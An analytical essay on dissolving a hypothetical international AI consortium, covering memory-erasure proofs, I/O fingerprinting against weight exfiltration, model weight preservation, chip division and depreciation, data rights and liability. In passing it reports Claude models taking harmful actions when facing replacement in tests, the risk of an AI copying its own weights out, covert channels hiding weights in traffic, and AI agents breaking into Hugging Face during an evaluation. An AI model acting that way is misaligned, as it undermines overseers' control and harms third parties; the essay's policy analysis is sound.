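Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven methods of proving that a device's memory has been erased, using three small devices of the kind found in sensors and household gadgets, in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. They found the methods practical, although slow devices could take several seconds. But the largest device had only 440 kilobytes of memory, and a one-terabyte model is more than two million times that size. One method requires work that grows with the square of the memory size, and another can prove the erasure of only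 1/32 of the memory. With the newer methods, a checker could be confident after 71 timed questions that a device had erased 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a cheat.

These methods are meant to remove malicious software, not to stop an expert from recovering the old data with forensic tools. If inspectors can physically reach a drive, the consortium would do better to destroy it in front of them.

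Even if an erasure method worked on a whole data centre, it would prove only that those machines were empty. Barnett thinks a state might be unable to convince others that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. The members would therefore have to track the copies from the beginning rather than search for them at the end.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre to compute hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate facility check it without revealing its contents. The operator could not substitute other data, because the hashes would not match. In June 2026 this was still a design, but the researchers expected a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing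 a small team of engineers for a few months.

An operator could hide a model's weights inside output that looked harmless, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, so inspectors would have to do more than look for a large file leaving the building. Cankaya and colleagues' design includes a gateway that would remove some hidden signals, such as messages in the timing of the traffic. The design covers only the cables, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out. The members would also need to install the system before training began, since it could not account for copies that had left earlier.

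### Keeping retired models

A decision to delete a model might conflict with a developer's promise to keep it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retires old models because the cost of keeping them available to users rises roughly in proportion to their number, but it describes preserving the weights as a small, low-cost step.

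The company gives several reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some of its Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, so a milder form of retirement might reduce that risk. More speculatively, the models might have morally relevant preferences. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, which includes interviewing the model about its retirement.

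Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models' weights. He thinks a developer could plausibly have to shut down a dangerous AI in a hurry. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because someone might steal them, or the AI or a related model might copy them out. One reader replied that the company could keep such a model isolated and offline, as governments keep smallpox virus.

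Isolating the weights would remove much of the risk, and investigators might need them to work out why the AI had become dangerous. But the company alone would still hold something that could harm people far beyond its customers. Splitting the encryption key among several governments would be safer, if the company had no unencrypted copy.

The promise originally lasted only for Anthropic's lifetime. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggested that the company commit to finding another custodian if it closed before the weights were safe to release. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says the company will try to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist, but doesn't name a custodian. It also allows for deletion in extreme cases, such as when the law requires it.

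That exception could matter if a consortium hired Anthropic and later voted to delete a model. Even if the consortium owned the weights, its vote might not count as a legal requirement for an American company unless the contract or American law made it one. The founders could avoid a dispute with a contract that requires the contractor to follow the consortium's decision and names a body to enforce this after the consortium closes.

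## Who would receive the chips, the data and the debts

Chips are easier to divide than model weights, because a member that hands over a chip no longer has it, and used chips have a market price. But every chip is in a data centre on some member's territory, and chips lose value much faster than a harbour or a palace. If a consortium took as long to divide its chips as the East African states took to divide their railway, the chips might be worth little by the end.

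### The European rule for shared supercomputers

EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, places each machine with a "hosting entity" that has the building and staff to run it. The EU's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC has rules for transferring ownership of a machine to its host, either while EuroHPC is operating or when it closes, which should happen at the end of 2033.

EuroHPC owns the largest machines outright, although the EU pays at most half their cost and the host's state, alone or with others, pays most of the rest. Five years after such a machine passes its acceptance test, the governing board can transfer it to the host, sell it to someone else or scrap it. A host that takes the machine pays EuroHPC the machine's remaining value. If the board scraps it, EuroHPC and the host split the cost. EuroHPC owns only a share of each mid-range machine, and that share passes to the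 host once the machine has fully depreciated, so the host should have little to pay.

When EuroHPC closes, liquidators use its assets to pay its debts and the cost of the closure. The five-year wait apparently no longer applies, but a host that keeps a machine still owes its residual value. The remaining members then share any surplus in proportion to their financial contributions. The regulation treats running costs that hosts pay themselves as contributions in kind, so a state that had paid a machine's electricity bill for years would probably not get a larger share for it.

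EuroHPC follows the contribution rule but adds a requirement that CERN's clause lacks. Before it starts buying a machine, it must sign a hosting agreement that includes a method for calculating the machine's residual value. The EU's Court of Justice hears any dispute.

In January 2026 the EU adopted different terms for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states at least match that. A consortium, which can include private companies, pays the rest and all the running costs. EuroHPC owns the EU's part for at least five years. If the consortium then takes it over, it covers the residual value with computing time instead of cash.

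This suits a buyer that is short of money, and it works because the EU will still exist to use the hours. A dissolved AI consortium could not collect them, so the host would have to owe them directly to the former members, though creditors would still want cash.

### Dividing the chips by equity

The equity shares in MacAskill's draft treaty can show how a rule for sharing the surplus would work. Suppose the consortium's chips are worth $100 billion, half of them in the United States and half in the other eight founding states, as the draft requires for its computing. The consortium owes $20 billion and has no other assets. Dividing the $80 billion surplus by equity would give these results, in billions of dollars:

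| | Equity | Chips held | Share of surplus | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 50 | 41.6 | pays 8.4 |
| Other founders | 15% | 50 | 12.0 | pay 38.0 |
| Countries that respect the limits | 10% | 0 | 8.0 | receive 8.0 |
| Later buyers of equity | 23% | 0 | 18.4 | receive 18.4 |
| Creditors | – | – | – | receive 20.0 |

With the symbols used earlier, where $h_i$ is the value of what member $i$ holds and $p_i$ its percentage, each member pays

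$$t_i = h_i - p_i\,(A - D).$$

The other founders would have to pay more than three quarters of the value of the chips on their territory, because MacAskill puts half the computing outside the United States but gives the allies there only 15% of the equity. He places the computing there partly to stop the United States from taking over the project. If every member hosted chips in proportion to its equity, each would owe only its share of the debts, but most of the chips would then be in the United States, and the allies would have less protection against a takeover.

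The hosts could avoid the bill by owning the chips from the start and renting them to the consortium. The liquidator would then only have to end the leases. But a host that owned its data centre could threaten to leave at any time and take a large part of the consortium's computing with it.

### If a host refuses to pay

If the United States refused to pay its $8.4 billion, the other founders' $38 billion would still cover the $20 billion of debts and leave $18 billion for members entitled to $26.4 billion, so each would get about 68% of its share. If the other founders refused and the United States paid, the creditors would receive only $8.4 billion, and the members without chips would get nothing.

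The eight allies would be unlikely to all refuse to pay at once. If one with an eighth of the allied chips and equity refused, the others could absorb the loss of the $4.75 billion it owed. But each refusal would give the remaining hosts less reason to pay.

Moving the chips instead of the money would not help much. A host that refused to pay could also stop the chips at its border. Even with a willing host, the move would be unusual, because owners rarely dismantle or move a rack of chips once they have installed it, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The recipient would also need much more than the chips. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a working cluster from 128 second-hand chips and other used parts. At March 2026 prices, the chips made up only about a third of its $22,000 cost, and the rest went on items such as processors, circuit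 boards and network equipment.

Export rules could further reduce the number of possible recipients. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. A liquidator would then have to find buyers among those states. The agreement would also include a registry with a unique number for each chip, which would make the inventory easier than Umbricht's was in East Africa.

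The other members would need a way to make the host pay. The founders could use the kill switches in Forethought's design against any host that kept its chips without paying. Disabling the chips would make them useless to the host but wouldn't raise any money for the other members. Someone would also need the authority to turn the chips back on once the host had paid, and by then the consortium might no longer exist.

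Control over future supplies would be a better source of pressure, because a host that wants the next generation of chips has a reason to pay what it owes for the last one. The United States and the Netherlands could use this pressure against most of the other founders, while New Zealand could not use it against anyone.

### What a seven-year dispute would cost

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda took seven years to agree on their shares. If chips lost 30% of their value every year, a fleet worth $100 billion at the start of such a dispute would be worth

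$$100 \times 0.7^7 \approx 8.2$$

billion dollars at the end.

Prices of used chips suggest that 30% is a reasonable guess, and possibly too low. Cao and colleagues collected second-hand prices for two of Nvidia's AI chips. The V100 cost $10,000 at its release in May 2018, and bulk buyers could get one for $60 in March 2026. The A100 fell from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900 in March 2026. On average, the V100's price fell 48% a year and the A100's fell 27%.

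| Yearly loss | Value left after seven years ($ billion) | Time until the chips are worth less than the $20 billion debt |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (A100) | 11 | 5.1 years |
| 30% (assumed) | 8 | 4.5 years |
| 48% (V100) | 1 | 2.5 years |

At any of these rates, the $80 billion surplus would become a deficit before the members finished arguing over it, even if the debts carried no interest.

The yearly averages may still understate the loss, because Cao and colleagues found that chips lose value faster as they age. Their fitted curves put both chips at about 2% of launch price after seven years. But the A100 had been on sale for less than six years, so its figure is a forecast. The researchers also had no bulk prices for roughly the first three years of either chip.

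Rents are more encouraging. Before late 2025, most observers expected rents for the H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip, to fall considerably as newer chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, but they rose. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the H100's rent rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour, because companies could not get enough newer chips. By late November it was almost 60% higher than a year earlier, although 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) mentions an analysis that tight credit may have caused the increase. At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

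A shortage can therefore support the value of fairly recent chips for a year or more, but it supports the value of old ones less. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares median rents in October 2024 and November 2026. Rents for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while rents for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, or about 22% a year. A consortium that closed during a shortage might get a good price if it sold its chips at once. After a seven-year dispute, even its newest chips would be at least seven years old, the age the A100 will reach in 2027.

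### Agreeing on a price

The members might also disagree about what the chips were worth on the day the consortium closed. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) describes four ways to value a chip. Its book value is what the owner paid, less depreciation. Its value in use is what it will earn for its present owner, and its exit value is what a buyer would pay. Its replacement value is what the same amount of computing would cost to buy today.

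Book value and replacement value can differ widely. Suppose a chip cost $40,000 three years ago and the accountants spread the cost over six years, so its book value is now $20,000. If new chips can do the same work for $9,000, its replacement value is less than half its book value. At the same ratio, a fleet with a book value of $100 billion would have a replacement value of $45 billion, and using the lower figure would reduce the surplus from $80 billion to $25 billion.

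The other founders would then pay $18.75 billion instead of $38 billion, and the later buyers would receive $5.75 billion instead of $18.4 billion. The American payment would rise only from $8.4 billion to $9.5 billion, because the United States holds about as large a share of the chips as of the equity. The United States would have the least at stake in the argument over price, which might make it a useful mediator or leave it with no reason to hurry.

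Value in use is the hardest of the four for outsiders to check, and it depends heavily on the host's electricity supply. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that a chip's residual value approaches zero when its power and cooling cost more than its output would sell for. Some operators still find uses for old chips. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, runs its chips intensively for five or six years and then more lightly for several more. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company has rented out A100s on contracts running into 2029.

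A much more pessimistic estimate in Fortune (2026) is that an H100 earns $36,000 in its second year but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. H100s still rented for high prices four years after their release, which is evidence against that estimate, at least for 2026.

The founders could copy EuroHPC and choose a method of valuing the chips before they bought them. Exit value is probably the fairest because it doesn't rely on the host's own forecasts. But Rajgopal warns that the market for used chips is thin and that a single day's price can be misleading, so an average over the previous year would be safer.

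The date of the valuation matters even more than the method. If the members valued the chips when they settled, a host could use them for seven years and then pay almost nothing. If they valued the chips on the day of closure and charged interest from then, the host would bear the cost of delay, a cost Kenya largely avoided.

### Which data may pass to a successor

Each member could have a full copy of the consortium's data, but outsiders would have rights in much of it. Whether a successor could lawfully receive particular data would depend on where the data came from.

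| Kind of data | Who can object | What a successor could normally receive |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed, such as a news archive | The copyright owner | A copy, if the licence or the owner allows it |
| Personal, such as health records | Regulators and the people concerned | What it needs for the same or a compatible purpose |
| Supplied by a state | That state | Whatever the state agrees to release |
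| Generated by the consortium's models | Mainly the members | Most of it, apart from private or dangerous material |

Under American law, the holder of a non-exclusive copyright licence generally can't pass it on without the owner's permission. A publisher that had given a public research project a low price might refuse a commercial successor or charge it more. The consortium could avoid this by negotiating licences that covered any successor its members chose, though publishers would probably charge more.

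Material copied from the web could cause a similar problem. EU copyright law lets research organizations copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, even if the owners object. A company must respect those objections. The same dataset could therefore be lawful for a research consortium to hold but unlawful for the company that bought it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a new holder of personal data to have its own legal basis for using it and restricts transfers outside the EU. It also limits new uses, so if patients or governments had provided hospital records for drug research, a liquidator could not simply sell them to an advertising company. The consortium's immunity might have kept regulators away while it existed, but an ordinary company that received the data would have no such protection. The members would therefore have to settle, before the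 transfer, any doubts about how the consortium had collected the data.

Data from a member state should be the simplest to handle, since the liquidator can ask the state what it wants. The Security Council did much the same with the governments that had supplied intelligence on Iraq. But this works only if staff have labelled each file with its source and conditions. Once they have mixed millions of documents into one training set, it may be impossible to give a state its own data back. Even if they can return the data, the models will keep much of what they learned from it.

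The members would have the most freedom with data their own models had produced, such as solved problems, computer code or simulated conversations. American courts do not recognize copyright in material that a machine produced without a human author, so the consortium might have to protect this data by keeping it secret. It would also have to check the data before sharing it, because members could use a large enough collection of outputs to train a new model to imitate the original, which could defeat the purpose of sealing the weights.

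### Code, records and what staff know

The consortium would own the code its staff wrote, but its contractors would bring their own software. Unless its contracts included licences that survived dissolution, the members might receive training code that would not run without the contractors' tools. ITER's members avoided part of this problem with licences that outlast the project.

The code is easy to copy, so every member could have it. But spreading code for training new models could be more dangerous than spreading the weights of an old model, so the members might limit the code more strictly, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with confidential research in 2025.

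A liquidator cannot divide what people know. Scientists on loan from member states would take part of that knowledge home, as British scientists did from Los Alamos. The contractor would probably gain the most, because its engineers would stay together and remember which experiments failed. A member that wanted a fair share of the expertise would have to place its own people in the project from the start.

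The founders could try to restrict where scientists worked afterwards, as the MAGIC proposal suggests. But California, where several leading AI companies are based, enforces almost no promises by employees not to work for a competitor. It does protect trade secrets, so a former scientist could join a rival but could not legally take the consortium's files. It is hard to prove, however, that someone has used a secret from memory.

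When the consortium closes, its records of safety tests, incidents and training runs need more protection than ordinary office files. A successor needs them to run the models safely, and a court may need them to decide who caused an accident. A member that feared a lawsuit might want them deleted. EU data law allows an organization to keep personal data needed for a legal claim, so privacy is not a good reason to destroy all the records at once.

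Someone also has to remain to explain the records. EuroHPC's regulation requires the European Commission to carry out a final evaluation within six months of the winding-up, and no later than two years after the process begins. The Commission can do this because it is a separate institution that will still have staff after EuroHPC closes. An AI consortium would have to name an equivalent body.

### Power contracts, loans and pensions

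Under its regulation, EuroHPC can't commit more money than it has or than its members have promised, and its members are liable for its debts only up to the amount of their contributions. The regulation is much vaguer about contracts that outlast EuroHPC, requiring only an "ad hoc procedure" for them.

The electricity contract could be one of the largest of these. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, which would use 43.8 million megawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously. At an assumed $50 a megawatt-hour, that would cost about $2.2 billion a year, so a contract with ten years left would commit the consortium to about $22 billion.

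The loss would be much smaller if someone else wanted the power. If the liquidator could resell it at $40, the consortium would lose $10 on each megawatt-hour, or $438 million a year. If the market price had risen to $60, the contract would be an asset worth the same amount. The easiest solution is for whoever takes the data centre, usually the host, to take the power contract too. The host should be able to deduct any loss on the contract from what it owes for the chips.

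Lenders could restrict what the liquidator did with the chips. Cape Fear Advisors reports that loan agreements forbid CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, three companies that rent out computing power, from selling their AI servers. A consortium that had borrowed on similar terms would need its lenders' consent to divide the chips.

Chips are also poor security for a long loan. A lender with the same margin as the Tin Council's banks would hold chips worth 125% of its loan. If the chips lost 27% of their value a year, they would be worth less than the loan after about eight and a half months. At 48% a year, it would take about four months. The lender would therefore want fast repayment or a guarantee from the members, but a guarantee could undo the limit on the members' liability.

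Pensions are easier to settle if the organization never runs its own fund. EuroHPC's employees work under the EU's general staff rules, so their pensions belong to a scheme that will outlast it. The League and the East African Community had no such scheme. A new consortium could join an established scheme and pay its contributions every month, so it would owe little when it closed.

### Claims that arrive after closure

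Unlike a bank that has lent money, someone harmed by a model may not learn of the harm for years. By then the consortium might have distributed its assets. If it had licensed or published the model, other people could still be using it, and new harm could occur long after the consortium had ceased to exist.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July, when the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI still existed and had money four months after the attack. If a consortium had trained the agents and closed in September, California might have had nobody to sue except the contractor, which could have replied that it had followed the consortium's instructions.

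The members could keep part of the surplus in a reserve fund for such claims, but it is difficult to choose the right size. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year, for ten years, of causing $5 billion of harm. The expected cost is $1 billion, and the chance of at least one such event is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

A $1 billion fund would cover only a fifth of the harm from a single event. A $5 billion fund would most likely sit unused for ten years while the members asked for their money back. A reserve is better suited to frequent, smaller claims, such as unpaid invoices, disputes with staff and leaks of personal data.

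A reserve would also make the chips harder to divide. If the members in the earlier example held back $20 billion, the hosts would have to provide that in cash too. The American payment would rise from $8.4 billion to $18.8 billion, and the other founders' from $38 billion to $41 billion. Building up the reserve during the project would be easier, as ITER intends to do for its decommissioning. An AI consortium could pay into the reserve each time it released a model, since each release adds to the possible claims.

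Insurance could cover some of the larger losses. EuroHPC has to take out "appropriate insurance", although the regulation sets no amount. Many liability policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so a closing organization needs run-off cover for later claims, paid for in advance. Insurers would probably set a fairly low limit for a powerful AI model, because they have little experience estimating such losses and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

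For the largest losses, probably only the members would have enough money. Each could promise to pay up to a fixed amount, like the unpaid capital that backs the AIIB. Space law offers a stronger precedent. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, a state with a claim against an international organization must go to the organization first. If the organization has not paid the agreed compensation within six months, the state can pursue the members that are parties to the convention, which are jointly liable. Governments accepted this liability for falling satellites, whose victims could not have asked for a guarantee beforehand. Many people harmed by an AI model would be in the same position.

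The members would probably insist on a cap on their liability, since an AI accident could cost far more than a satellite crash. They would also need to decide who could bring a claim. The space convention leaves claims to states, as the East African agreement did. A fund for AI claims would need a trustee who could pay individuals and companies directly, and a tribunal to hear them if the trustee refused.
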